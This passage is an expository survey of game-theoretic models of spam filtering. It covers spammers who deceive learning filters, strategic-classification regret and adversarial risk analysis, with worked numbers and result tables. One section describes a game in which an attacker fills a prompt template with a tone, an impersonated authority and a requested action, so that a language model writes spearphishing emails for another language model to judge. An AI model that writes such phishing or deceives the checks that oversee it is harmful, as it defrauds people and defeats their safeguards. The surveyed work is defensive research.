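Making inspection easier works better in this model, even though nobody inspects. If κ falls to 2, the reader would start to inspect when only 8% of forwarded mail is malicious, so the attacker has to limit malicious mail. The loss falls from 125 to 44 with the weak filter and from 142.5 to 64 with the improved one. Ball and colleagues therefore recommend combining better filters with measures that make messages easier to check, such as training.

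The paper has no data, and its result relies on an attacker who can multiply the volume of mail at little or no cost. An attacker who had to pay a substantial amount per message would not send 490 to get 24.5 accepted. The economic models of spam volume, where costs and a limited supply of buyers hold spammers back, give more mixed predictions about the effect of better filters. The reader in the paper's model also has to know how much malicious mail is arriving, which is hard to judge if the filter has already removed most of it.

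### Language models as sender and reader

The attacker in that model chooses only the volume of mail. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (Zhu, 2025) examines the wording of messages in a game where large language models (LLMs) write and read them. The example is spearphishing, which is phishing aimed at a particular person. The target is a professor with a grant application under review.

The attacker chooses a prompt for a language model instead of choosing a message directly. It writes the prompt by filling in a template with a tone, an authority to impersonate, an action to request and a reason for the request. The model then produces messages with probabilities that depend on the prompt. The recipient is also a language model. It chooses a prompt for judging whether the email is authentic, and then clicks on the link or ignores it.

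The attacker doesn't know how the recipient reasons, so it works from a conjecture. Zhu suggests several, such as a recipient who reacts to deadlines, one who avoids unfamiliar addresses and one who complies with anything that sounds like official policy. The attacker picks the prompt that does best against its current conjecture, compares the predicted clicks with the actual ones, and switches to the conjecture that best fits the actual ones. In equilibrium, the prompt is the best one for the conjecture, and the conjecture is the best available fit to the recipient's behaviour. The conjecture can still be wrong, because the right model may not be among the attacker's candidates.

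The numbers in Zhu's spearphishing example are illustrative and do not come from an experiment with a language model. Zhu supposes that the attacker's model writes one particular email with probability 0.94 and that a cautious recipient clicks on it with probability 0.27, and multiplies the two to get a success rate of 25.4%. This calculation leaves out the other 6% of emails. If the recipient clicked on all of them, the rate would be 31.4%.

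The game also lacks an honest sender. In a signalling game, the recipient sometimes clicks because the email may well be genuine, and the prior is the probability that it is. In Zhu's example every email is an attack, so the 27% is how often the recipient is fooled, and one cannot use the model to derive it from the share of real grant notices in the professor's inbox.

Scammers can face the same problem. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) describes automated agents that pose as victims to extract details such as the bank accounts that receive stolen money. The scammer has to guess from the conversation whether the victim is real.

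## Learning about a spammer over many rounds

Most spammers send more than one message, and a filter that keeps a record of earlier messages can learn how readily the sender disguises them, so it relies less on the prior it was given. But a spammer who knows that the filter is learning may behave differently to mislead it.

### A spammer who looks harmless first

Suppose the filter plays the hidden-cost game of the first section twice against the same spammer, with q = 1/2. Disguise costs the cheap type 1 and the expensive type 5, so the expensive type never uses it. After round one, the filter learns whether the message was plain or disguised, even if it delivered the message.

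In a single round, the cheap type disguised 4/5 of its messages and the filter was strict 3/4 of the time. If both sides start this way, a plain first message comes from the cheap type with probability

(1/2 × 1/5) / (1/2 × 1/5 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/6

This is below 2/5, the point where strictness becomes worthwhile, so the filter is lenient in round two. A cheap-type spammer can then disguise the second message and earn 3. Disguising the first message would have revealed the spammer's type and made the second round worth 0 on average, as in the game with known costs.

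The cheap type can therefore gain by looking harmless first. How much depends on the discount factor γ, the value of a payoff in round two as a fraction of the same payoff in round one. If the filter is strict in round one with probability s, the cheap type's expected total is

Plain message first: 0 + 3γ

Disguised message first: 4(1 − s) − 1 + 0

With s at 3/4, the second total is 0, so every cheap-type spammer would send plain spam in round one. The filter would then have no reason to be strict in that round, and disguise would pay again. In equilibrium the two totals must be equal:

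3 − 4s = 3γ, so s = 3(1 − γ)/4

If γ is 0.8, the filter is strict in round one with probability 0.15, compared with 0.75 in a single-round game. It has to be this lenient because otherwise no cheap-type spammer would give up the advantage of looking harmless.

The cheap type's behaviour in round one doesn't change. The filter is still indifferent when 2/5 of all messages are disguised, so the cheap type still disguises 4/5 of its messages, and the filter correctly puts the chance of a cheap type at 1/6 after a plain message. The filter loses 2 in round one. In round two it loses 2 against the 2/5 of spammers who have revealed themselves and an average of 5/6 against the rest, for an overall average of 1.3.

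A naive filter would stay strict 3/4 of the time in round one and then update its belief as if the cheap type were still disguising 4/5 of its messages. Cheap-type spammers who understand this all send a plain message first. The filter then concludes that one in six senders of plain messages is the cheap type, when the true share is one in two. As a result, it is lenient in round two and loses 2.5 instead of the 0.83 it expects.

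| | Cheap type's total payoff (γ = 0.8) | Filter's total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with no memory | 0 | 4 |
| Naive filter | 2.4 | 4 |
| Equilibrium | 2.4 | 3.3 |

The naive filter loses exactly as much as a filter with no memory. It applied Bayes' rule correctly, but to a strategy that spammers had stopped using. Against spammers who thought only about the current message, the naive filter would have lost 3.3 as well.

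The example assumes that the filter can tell when two messages come from the same spammer. If a spammer opens a new account after each disguised message, the filter has to start again from its prior. The filter also has to learn the form of the messages it delivered, which in practice means relying on recipients to report them. But spammers may be less patient than the example assumes, as Brückner thought. With γ at 0.1, the filter is strict 67.5% of the time in round one, and looking harmless earns the cheap type only 0.3.

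*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studies a more general form of this trick, in which a leader tries to learn a follower's payoffs and the follower consistently behaves as if it had another type's payoffs. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) examines which false payoffs are best for the follower. In the small game, a cheap-type spammer would gain nothing by imitating the expensive type permanently, because the expensive type never disguises a message and so earns 0. The trick works only if the spammer stops imitating the expensive type while the filter still believes it is facing that type.

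### Learning slowly on purpose

The cheap type of spammer gets its reward for looking harmless in the next round. If the filter waits before acting on what it learns, that reward comes later and is worth less to the spammer. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) turns this delay into a general method for a leader who doesn't know the follower's payoffs.

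Suppose payoffs in each round lie between 0 and 1, and the filter acts on each observation only after D rounds. A spammer with discount factor γ can then gain at most

γ^D / (1 − γ)

by misleading the filter, so it never pays to sacrifice more than this in the current round. With γ at 0.8, a delay of 21 rounds brings the limit below 0.05. With γ at 0.99, it takes 757 rounds. The spammer's choices are then nearly best responses to the current filter, and the filter needs only a learning method that tolerates small errors.

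A simple way to create the delay is to run D copies of the filter in rotation, each learning from every Dth message. This can multiply the total loss from learning by D. Haghtalab and colleagues found that processing observations in batches is often more efficient, but with either approach the filter is slow to respond to real changes in spam. Their method needs no prior over the spammer's costs, but for classification it needs γ, and it is unclear where an operator would get that number for spammers.

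### Learning from frequencies

Players who learn from experience, like those in the Chilean thesis on phishing, need a rule for choosing a move based on past rounds, and a standard one is fictitious play. As *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (2025) defines it, each player assumes that the opponent chooses at random with fixed probabilities, estimates these from the opponent's past moves, and plays the best response for the current round.

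In fictitious play, each player watches the other's moves and doesn't need to know the other's payoffs. If both players use it in the small game with k = 1, the share of disguised spam approaches 2/5 and the share of strict rounds approaches 3/4, which are the Nash equilibrium values.

But a spammer who knows that the filter uses this rule can do much better. The filter is lenient whenever less than 2/5 of past spam was disguised and strict whenever the share was higher, so the spammer can predict its setting. The spammer sends disguised spam when the filter is about to be lenient and plain spam when it is about to be strict, which keeps the disguised share at about 2/5. The spammer then earns an average of 1.2 a message instead of 0. The filter loses 5 in two-fifths of rounds and 2 in the rest, an average of 3.2, although it could have lost only 2 a round by always being strict.

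The signalling game in the 2025 paper is about network defence, and the defender's type is redrawn at random at the start of each round. No player can build a reputation, according to the paper, so the trick from the two-round example can't be used.

### Simulated rounds

An operator can also play the rounds in advance against a simulated spammer. Wang, Liu and Chawla built a spam filter this way, as Barwick reported in *Computerworld Australia*. The simulated spammer and a classifier respond to each other until neither can do better by changing, and the filter then trains on the equilibrium they reach. Chawla said that the filter was more accurate than a normal one and deteriorated much more slowly, so it would need fewer upgrades. The simulated spammer has no private type, so the filter forms no beliefs about it that the spammer could manipulate.

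The usual simulated spammer can change every feature of a message at will, with a deduction from its payoff that depends on the total change. In *Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning* (2018), Yin, Wang and colleagues objected that a spammer also needs the altered message to remain effective as spam. They argued that spammers can achieve this by changing only a few features, and that the best defence is an ℓ1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the filter's weights. This penalty tends to set many weights to zero, so the filter relies on fewer words. Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with the tests of Rota Bulò and colleagues, in which filters that spread their weights evenly performed best against an attacker who could change a limited number of words. Which defence works better may depend on exactly how the simulated attacker's changes are limited.

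### The Repeated Bayesian Sequential Game

In the position paper *Towards a Repeated Bayesian Stackelberg Game Model for Robustness Against Adversarial Learning*, Dasgupta and Collins proposed combining repeated play with a prior over attackers. They and McCarrick developed the idea into a working system, the Repeated Bayesian Sequential Game, in *Playing to Learn Better*.

The attacker's type is the strength of the attack, meaning how heavily the attacker alters each text. Strength 0 is clean text, and the experiments go up to strength 3. The filter doesn't adjust word weights, which would be impractical for a large neural network. It chooses among ready-made classifiers: L0, trained on clean text, and L1 and L2, which had extra training on texts altered at strengths 1 and 2. The payoffs from classifier j against an attack of strength i are

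Filter's payoff = (chance that j is right) × (value of being right) − (cost of using j)

Attacker's payoff = (chance that j is wrong) × (value of the mistake) − (cost of strength i)

The filter can't observe the strength, so it averages its payoff over its current beliefs about i.

The filter forms these beliefs by playing against a model of the attacker. In each round of this self-play, the filter chooses probabilities for its three classifiers. The simulated attacker sees these probabilities, draws a strength and sends ten texts. Both sides receive their payoffs and play again, so the possible sequences of moves form a tree, which the program explores to a depth of 20.

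The tree is too large to search completely, so the program needs a rule for deciding which branch to follow. One rule picks the best response given current beliefs. The other, called upper confidence bound, also gives a bonus to moves that the program has seldom tried:

bonus = 2 √(2 ln N / n)

where N counts visits to the current position and n counts how often the program has tried the move from there. When it reaches an unexplored position, the program plays quickly to the depth limit and passes the resulting payoffs back up the tree.

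After each pass through the tree, the filter updates its beliefs in one of two ways. The version called fictitious play simply counts:

P(strength i | classifier j) = (times i followed j) / (times the filter used j)

The Bayesian version instead estimates how often each classifier went with each strength and combines this with the existing belief:

P(strength i | classifier j) = P(j | i) × P(i) / P(j)

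The data were Yelp reviews, which the classifiers sorted into positive and negative, not email. The attack replaced the character that most influenced the classifier, once for strength 1, twice for strength 2 and three times for strength 3. In each test of the game, 98% of the texts had the same strength. The table shows the percentage of reviews classified correctly:

| Texts | L0 alone | L1 alone | L2 alone | Game, confidence bound | Game, best response |
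|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.9 | 94.3 | 94.0 | 93.2 | 93.0 |
| Strength 1 | 86.8 | 88.0 | 87.8 | 87.2 | 86.7 |
| Strength 2 | 77.1 | 79.2 | 81.5 | 80.6 | 80.8 |
| Strength 3 | 68.1 | 70.6 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 70.9 |

The game was supposed to match the classifier to the attack, and these are the percentages of the time that it used L0, L1 and L2:

| Texts | Confidence bound: L0, L1, L2 | Best response: L0, L1, L2 |
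|---|---|---|
| Clean | 44, 29, 27 | 58, 10, 32 |
| Strength 1 | 40, 24, 36 | 34, 47, 19 |
| Strength 2 | 24, 25, 51 | 29, 28, 43 |
| Strength 3 | 40, 20, 40 | 32, 32, 36 |

With the best-response rule, the game used the matching classifier most often for clean text and for attack strengths 1 and 2. No classifier was trained on strength 3. With the confidence bound, the game used L1 least often against strength 1, the attack L1 was trained for.

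*Playing to Learn Better* describes the game's accuracy as comparable to L2's, but L2 alone was more accurate in every row. In five of the eight cases, picking a classifier at random would have been slightly more accurate on average than the game. The argument for the game is that L0 and L1 take fewer resources to use, which gave it a higher payoff than L2 alone. But the three classifiers have the same design, and the paper is motivated by the effort of gathering altered texts and training on them. An operator who has already trained L2 may as well use it for everything.

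A separate test measured how quickly the filter's beliefs approached the true mix of strengths, averaged over ten runs with randomly chosen mixes. Fictitious play and Bayesian updating both came within 5% after about six passes. Fictitious play settled sooner than Bayesian updating, but with a larger error.

This success is weak evidence about learning from a real spammer. The simulated attacker drew the strength of each attack from a fixed distribution whatever the filter did, so it never tried to look harmless first. The paper acknowledges that a real attacker might use "low and slow strategies to misguide the learner". In self-play, the filter also sees the strength of each attack afterwards, whereas a mail provider sees only the altered message.

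### Learning without knowing what spammers want

*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the filter never sees an original spam message, doesn't know what any spammer's changes cost and has no prior over those costs. The costs may differ for every spammer and needn't follow any distribution. The filter can learn only from what spammers do, which economists call their revealed preferences.

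In each round the filter commits to word weights w, and a sender arrives with an original message x. An honest sender sends x unchanged. A spammer sees w and sends the altered message x̂ that maximises

w·x̂ − f(x̂ − x)

where f is the cost of the changes. In this model a higher score w·x̂ means that the message looks more legitimate. The filter then learns whether the message was spam and incurs a logistic loss or the loss of an ordinary support vector machine.

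Dong and colleagues let only spammers alter their mail in this model, for a practical reason. If honest senders also responded to the filter, the best filter might be one that relies on every honest sender making an effort to get past it.

The measure of success is Stackelberg regret, which Roussillon and Loiseau also used for the online version of their randomised filter. It allows for the different messages that spammers would have written for other weights:

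Stackelberg regret = Σ loss(w_t, x̂_t(w_t)) − min over w of Σ loss(w, x̂_t(w))

Here x̂_t(w) is the message that sender t would send to a filter with weights w. If regret grows more slowly than the number of messages, the average loss approaches that of the best fixed filter. When the senders come from a fixed population, this is also the best filter to commit to when moving first in a one-round Stackelberg game.

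The filter can find good weights by moving downhill on its loss curve, provided that the curve has no false bottoms. The spammers' reactions can create such bottoms even if the loss is well behaved for fixed mail. Dong and colleagues proved that this doesn't happen if f satisfies three conditions:

- Every change has a positive cost.
- The function f is convex.
- Multiplying a change by any factor a multiplies its cost by a^r, for some fixed r above 1.

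The squared distance meets all three, with r = 2. If f is half the squared distance, the spammer's best response is x̂ = x + w, which raises the score by ‖w‖². This increase is convex in the weights, so the filter's loss on spam is convex too. The spammer with a linear loss in Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg game responds in the same way.

The third condition rules out a cost that is proportional to the size of the change. With such a cost, doubling the change doubles both the gain in score and the cost, so a spammer either changes nothing or keeps increasing the change without limit. The first condition rules out free changes for the same reason. A spammer who could add invisible text at no cost would have no best response, because more text would always be better.

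But these problems arise partly because the model's spammer keeps gaining from a higher score even after the message has passed the filter. A real spammer gains nothing more once the message is in the inbox, so they would eventually have no reason to add more disguise, even if disguise had no drawback.

The learning method treats honest mail and spam differently. An honest message doesn't depend on the filter's weights, so the filter can calculate which small change in the weights would have reduced its loss, and make that change. For spam, it can calculate only the loss from the weights it used, because the spammer would have sent a different message if the weights had been different. The filter therefore changes its weights by a small random amount before each message arrives. If the message is spam, it then moves the weights in the opposite direction, by an amount proportional to the loss.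 Because larger losses cause larger moves, over many messages the weights move on average toward lower loss.

With no spam, the regret after n messages is at most proportional to √n. If spam makes up a fixed share of mail and the filter uses d features, the bound is proportional to

√d × n^(3/4)

The average regret per message then shrinks in proportion to √d/n^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many messages. Leaving constants aside, the guarantee is of little use until n exceeds d², which is a million messages for a filter with 1,000 words and 250 billion for one with 500,000.

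The guarantee holds even if someone picks the worst possible sequence of senders in advance, but it assumes that each spammer responds to the current filter without trying to influence later ones. Haghtalab and colleagues extended the result to far-sighted senders by slowing the filter down. Their bound is larger by a factor of about (1/(1 − γ))^(1/4), which is roughly 3 when γ is 0.99. Like the online randomised filter, both methods need feedback after every message, which a mail provider may not get.

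### Why ordinary regret can mislead a filter

Most online learning algorithms minimise a different quantity, external regret. It compares the filter's loss with that of the best fixed weights on the mail that actually arrived:

External regret = Σ loss(w_t, x̂_t(w_t)) − min over w of Σ loss(w, x̂_t(w_t))

The only difference is in the last term, which leaves out how spammers would have reacted to the other weights.

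The two measures conflict even in the small game. Suppose k = 1, and spammers see the probability that the filter is strict and respond to it. The filter does best when that probability is just above 3/4. All spam then stays plain, and the filter loses about 1.5 a message. A lenient filter would have lost nothing on the same mail, so external regret is about 1.5 a message, even though the filter can't do any better. A filter with no external regret has to receive disguised spam 2/5 of the time and lose 2 a message, as in the Nash equilibrium, so its Stackelberg regret is 0.5 a message.

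Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, proved that the same conflict can arise with ordinary linear filters. Their senders gain only if a message passes, and each can move its features by at most a distance δ. Unlike in the model of Dong and colleagues, honest senders may adjust their mail too. The example has two possible filters, here called A and B, and four kinds of message. The table gives each filter's error rate:

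| | Mail written to pass A | Mail written to pass B |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 20% | 90% |
| Filter B | 5% | 25% |

Filter A is the better choice, because it misclassifies 20% of the mail it attracts, while B misclassifies 25%. But B looks better when the two are compared only on current mail, because it would have misclassified just 5% of the mail written for A. After a switch to B, senders write for B and its error rate rises to 25%. Switching back then looks much worse, because A would misclassify 90% of the new mail. Chen and colleagues showed that in this example any sequence of choices that makes one kind of regret negligible leaves the other growing in proportion to the number of messages.

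A provider that retrains its filter on last week's mail and compares candidate filters on that same mail is in effect minimising external regret. It could discover that filter A is better only by using A long enough for senders to respond to it.

Chen and colleagues designed an algorithm called Grinder to minimise Stackelberg regret instead. The sender can move a message by at most a distance δ, so the original lies within δ of the message that arrives, and whatever the sender would have sent to a different filter lies within 2δ of it. If a filter puts everything within that range on the same side of its boundary, Grinder can compute how that filter would have classified the sender's message. The classification remains uncertain only for filters whose boundaries pass within 2δ of the message that arrived.

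Grinder uses each message to cut the set of possible filters into smaller pieces. It keeps a score for each piece, picks a piece at random in a way that favours those with low estimated losses, and then picks a filter at random from within it. Its regret over T messages is at most proportional to

√( T × log(T V/v) × log(V/v) )

where V is the volume of the whole set of filters and v is the volume of the smallest piece. No method can guarantee regret below about √(T log(V/v′)), where v′ is the smallest piece that the senders' original messages alone would create, so Grinder is close to the best possible. In terms of the number of messages, this is a better rate than the n^(3/4) of Dong and colleagues, although the pieces can become very small.

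Even if a computer could measure the volume of each piece efficiently, which is itself a hard problem, Grinder's running time would grow as T^d, where T is the number of messages and d is the number of features. A thousand messages would take on the order of a million steps with two features and 10^30 with ten. Chen and colleagues present Grinder as a result about how much information a filter needs. They tested it on artificial data with two features, and over 1,000 rounds it beat a standard algorithm called EXP3 at all five values of δ they tried, from 0.05 to 0.5. Grinder's performance got worse as δ increased.

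### What a filter can infer from a blocked message

*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) shows how a filter can learn more from the messages it blocks. A sender alters a message only to get it past the filter. If a sender who could see the filter still had a message blocked, no change worth making would have got it through, so the message must be in its original form. The filter can then calculate how every other candidate filter would have fared against that sender. An algorithm that uses such observations has regret of order T^(3/4) over T rounds.

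The inference fails if spammers can't see the exact filter. In the small game, a strict filter blocks many disguised messages because the spammer must choose before knowing the filter's setting.

The paper's main algorithm achieves a regret of order √(T log N) over T rounds with N candidate filters, which matches the best possible rate. It does so by randomising and by sometimes using rules outside the N candidates. The bound depends on N only through its logarithm, so going from a thousand candidates to a million raises it by about 40%.

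Real spammers probably can't see the current filter and rely on their experience with earlier ones. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies senders who respond to past classifiers, and finds that hiding the current classifier can lead to more mistakes. If a filter changes often, it may receive mail written for an earlier version, which makes it harder to learn how senders respond to any one version.

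Learning is much easier if the filter can start with a short list of possibilities. In *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (2025), the leader sees some context before each round and has a set of hypotheses about how the context determines the follower's type. For a filter, the context might be the country or network a message came from. The leader's total regret is at most a fixed number that depends on the game and the hypotheses, but not on the number of rounds. This number can be small even when there are many hypotheses, since the leader doesn't need to distinguish between hypotheses for which the same filter is best. The result still requires followers to respond honestly to the current round, because a cheap-type spammer who began by acting like an expensive one would make the filter discard the correct hypothesis.

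### When the spammer is learning too

All these guarantees assume that spammers choose the best response to the filter, or close to it. A new spammer is more likely to try several disguises and keep the ones that work. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies how a leader can find its Stackelberg strategy against a follower who learns this way. Trying a strategy once isn't enough, because the follower's next move also depends on everything it learned before. The number of rounds needed can be very large, but it is manageable if the leader has a simulator of the follower that gives good advice. A mail provider would need a simulator of how spammers learn, which is hard to build without knowing their payoffs.

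If both sides learn, they may not reach any equilibrium of the repeated game. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) proves that they approximately reach a subgame perfect equilibrium if each player's regret stays low even when measured against a strategy that changes from round to round. This condition is demanding, and the paper leaves open whether players can always meet it.

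## A filter that models the spammer without assuming an equilibrium

Two sides that keep learning may never reach an equilibrium, but a mail provider still has to choose a filter. It can do so without predicting an equilibrium if it has some idea of what spammers want and expect. Adversarial risk analysis, which a group of statisticians based mostly in Madrid has applied to spam, uses such ideas to choose the filter.

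### What a common prior requires

Suppose each spammer in the small game gives up k units of payoff to use disguise, where k is spread evenly between 0 and 6 across spammers, and both sides know this distribution. If the filter is strict with probability s, disguise is worthwhile for spammers with k below 4(1 − s). The filter is indifferent when 2/5 of spammers use disguise, which means those with k below 2.4. In the Bayesian equilibrium, s is therefore 0.4, and the filter loses 2 on average.

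Spammers can't see s in this game, and to work it out they need to know the filter's prior. Suppose they wrongly think the filter expects costs of up to 12. They calculate that at most a third of spammers would ever use disguise, which is too few to make strictness worthwhile, so they expect a lenient filter. The two-thirds of actual spammers with k below 4 then disguise their spam. The filter, still strict 40% of the time, loses 2.8, even though both sides reasoned correctly from their beliefs.

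Assuming a common prior rules out this kind of disagreement. Ríos Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) object in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that the assumption is unrealistic in security. Players in a Bayesian game don't need to know each other's payoffs, but they must share a prior and know that they do. Spammers and mail providers try to hide what they know, so it is hard to see how they would come to share a prior. The objection also applies to the Bayesian regression game.

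Some equilibrium models weaken the assumption. The players in *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* learn the distribution of types as they play, but they must still agree on which family of distributions it belongs to. For example, spammers and filters would have to agree that costs follow a lognormal distribution, and could disagree only about its parameters.

### The filter's own probabilities

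The alternative draws on *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (Kadane and Larkey, 1982), which examines game theory when probabilities are one person's degrees of belief. A player can then treat the opponent's move like any other uncertain event, assign probabilities to it and choose the action with the highest expected payoff. Kadane and Larkey found that the distinction between zero-sum and other games then loses much of its importance, because the opponent's gains matter only as evidence of what the opponent will do.

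Adversarial risk analysis adds a procedure for finding the probabilities. The filter's designer writes down the spammer's decision problem and puts a probability distribution on each part the designer doesn't know. A computer then draws values from these distributions many times and solves the spammer's problem for each draw. The filter's probability that the spammer will use disguise is the share of draws in which disguise is the spammer's better choice.

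In the small game, a spammer who thinks the filter is strict with probability g expects to earn 4(1 − g) − k from disguise and 0 from plain spam. Suppose the filter's designer knows neither k nor g, and treats them as independent, with k uniform between 0 and 6 and g uniform between 0 and 1. One draw might give k = 1.2 and g = 0.5, so disguise would earn 0.8 and the simulated spammer uses it. Another might give k = 4.5 and g = 0.2, so disguise would lose 1.3 and the simulated spammer sends plain spam.

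This game is small enough to solve without simulation. For a given g, the chance that k is below 4(1 − g) is 4(1 − g)/6, which averages 1/3 over all g. A lenient filter therefore has an expected loss of 5 × 1/3 = 5/3, while a strict one loses 2, so the filter should be lenient.

Using the average values instead of the distributions would give a badly wrong forecast. With k = 3 and g = 1/2, the spammer loses 1 by using disguise, so the forecast would be no disguised spam. The forecast also depends on where the distributions end. If the designer thinks k can't exceed 4, the chance of disguise rises to 1/2 and the filter should be strict. The best policy changes at an upper limit of 5, and few designers could say with confidence whether the true limit is above or below that.

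The analysis gets easier if spammers can observe how often the filter is strict, because then g is no longer a guess. Only k is uncertain, and a filter that is strict with probability s expects to lose

2s + 5(1 − s) × 4(1 − s)/6

The loss is lowest at s = 0.7, where it is 1.7. A Bayesian Stackelberg game with the same prior would give the same answer, and only the filter needs the prior in that game too.

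### Working backwards from an altered message

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach*, turned this into a working spam filter. They started from the model of Dalvi and colleagues, in which the filter adds up the probabilities of every original that the spammer would have turned into the message received. With known payoffs, the spammer either would or wouldn't have made a given change. Naveiro and colleagues replace this yes or no with a probability:

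P(receive x′ | spam) = Σ P(x → x′) × P(x | spam)

The sum runs over every original x that a spammer could have sent as x′, including x′ itself. P(x | spam) comes from an ordinary naive Bayes filter trained on unaltered mail, and P(x → x′) is the probability that a spammer who starts with x would send x′. As in the earlier model, nobody alters legitimate mail.

For example, suppose half of all mail is spam and a message contains the word "meeting". In unaltered mail, 1 in 1,000 spam messages and 2 in 1,000 legitimate messages are identical to it, so an ordinary filter delivers it. Another 4 in 1,000 spam messages differ from it only in lacking "meeting". If the simulated spammer adds the word to 60% of those and leaves 90% of the spam that already had it unchanged, then 0.6 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.3 in 1,000 spam messages arrive in this form. The odds that the message is spam are now 3.3 to 2. The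 filter should therefore block it if both errors are equally bad, but deliver it if blocking a legitimate message is ten times as bad as delivering spam.

To find P(x → x′), the filter solves the spammer's problem. For each possible change, the spammer weighs the payoff from being blocked against the payoff from delivery, using their own estimate of the chance of being blocked. The filter draws these quantities at random:

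- The spammer's gain from delivery and loss from being blocked both average 5.
- Adding a word costs between 0.4 and 0.6.
- A further number describes how much the spammer likes taking risks.
- The spammer's estimate of the chance of being blocked comes from a beta distribution, a flexible distribution for quantities between 0 and 1.

The last item, what spammers expect from the filter, is the hard one because it depends on what they think the filter expects from them, which depends in turn on what they think the filter thinks they expect. Naveiro and colleagues stop after one step. They centre the beta distribution on the probability of spam that the filter would calculate if it gave every possible original full weight, regardless of which changes a spammer would prefer. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how widely the spammer's estimate may vary around that centre.

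### The spam experiment

The main tests used Spambase, where 39% of the emails are spam. Naveiro and colleagues recorded only whether each of 54 words was present. They trained on three-quarters of the mail and tested on the rest, with 100 random splits. A simulated spammer could add one word to each spam message in the test mail, and in later tests on three collections it could add two. The comparison was with naive Bayes. The first row comes from the same attack study as retold by Ríos Insua and colleagues:

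| Test mail | Naive Bayes: spam missed, legitimate mail blocked | Risk analysis: spam missed, legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Spambase, unaltered | 19%, 6.8% | – |
| Spambase, one word | 50%, 6.8% | 17.7%, 1.9% |
| Spambase, two words | 60.1%, 6.6% | 18.7%, 3.7% |
| Enron-Spam, two words | 100%, 28.3% | 30.5%, 13.2% |
| Ling-Spam, two words | 100%, 4.0% | 5.7%, 3.9% |

Both papers print the 6.8% as 0.680, which must be a misprint, because their accuracy figures would be impossible with so many false positives.

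In two of the collections, adding two words to each spam message was enough to get all of them past naive Bayes. The new filter stopped most of them. On Spambase it also blocked less legitimate mail than naive Bayes did, for the same reason that the filter of Dalvi and colleagues did. But on Enron-Spam the new filter blocked 13% of legitimate mail, which no provider would accept.

The experiment barely tests uncertainty over payoffs. The filter's distribution for the gain from delivery had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of only 0.1, and the simulated spammer's gain was 5. The spammer's cost of adding a word also equalled the average the filter assumed. The filter's information about this spammer's payoffs was therefore almost as accurate as that of the filter in Dalvi and colleagues' model about its own spammer.

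Naveiro and colleagues tested what happens when a filter is wrong about the spammer's beliefs. They varied the spammer's estimate of the chance of being blocked and compared their filter with a "game theoretic" one that treated this estimate as known. When the estimate was close to the assumed value, the two filters did about equally well, unless their filter allowed for a lot of variation, in which case it did worse. When the estimate was far from the assumed value, their filter did better. It classified at least 87% of messages correctly in all the tests.

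This supports allowing for uncertainty, but a Bayesian game does that too, and the experiment didn't include one. The variations were also random, whereas a real spammer may depart from the filter's expectations because doing so gets more spam through.

### Larger filters

The sum over possible originals soon becomes too long to compute. If the spammer may change any of the 54 words, every message has 2⁵⁴ possible originals. Checking a random half of the originals in the one-word test typically halved the running time and lowered accuracy only from 91.9% to 90.5%, but half of 2⁵⁴ is still far too many. The sum also needs a model of how often each exact message occurs in spam. Naive Bayes provides one, but logistic regression and most neural networks don't.

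*Protecting Classifiers from Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems by sampling plausible originals. The filter draws a message from a model of unaltered mail, along with a label for it. If the label is spam, a simulated spammer alters the message. If the result closely resembles the message that arrived, the filter keeps the original. Otherwise it discards the original and tries again. Once it has enough originals, it runs an ordinary classifier on each and averages the answers. Statisticians call this kind of sampling approximate Bayesian computation.

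*Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* (2020), by members of the same group, applied the method to Spambase with four classifiers: naive Bayes, logistic regression, a neural network and a random forest. For each message, the filter kept 20 possible originals and judged resemblance by the 11 words most important for classification. All four classifiers recovered most of the accuracy they had lost to the attack, and naive Bayes was more accurate than it had been on unaltered mail.

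Sampling still takes time for every message, and close matches get rarer as the number of features grows. For large problems, Gallego and colleagues therefore account for the attacker during training instead. *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* describes this version, in which a simulated attacker alters examples while the classifier is learning, so that half of the training examples are altered. Random noise in the training produces several slightly different sets of weights, which represent the attacker's uncertainty about the classifier. The finished filter averages their predictions. Logistic regression and a neural network trained this way also recovered from the attack on Spambase.

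But the larger method models a simpler spammer. In *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification*, the spammer's payoff is 1 if the message is delivered and 0 if it is blocked, and changes cost nothing, so the spammer picks the version least likely to be blocked. In the small game, this would mean setting k, the cost of disguise, to 0, and the spammer would then use the disguise whenever there was any chance that the filter was lenient. The filter is uncertain about the spammer's beliefs but not its payoffs, which leaves out part of the problem that adversarial risk analysis was meant to solve.

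In the group's more recent work, *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) leaves out payoffs and describes the attacker only by a probability distribution over altered versions of each input. The designer can build this distribution from known attacks with random settings, or train a neural network to produce it. The designer can again defend the classifier either while it is in use, by inferring the original input, or during training. Arce and colleagues mostly test the training defence, again because defending the classifier in use takes too much computation.

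Their tests used images of handwritten digits and measurements of wine and buildings, not email. These are some of the results for digits, with a strong attack that adjusts each image in 50 steps:

| Defence | Unaltered images classified correctly | Attacked images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% |
| Training on a one-step attack | 87% | 14% |
| Training on a one-step attack with random noise | 96% | 67% |
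| Training on a random mixture of attacks | 97% | 70% |
| Inferring the original during use | 89% | 81% |

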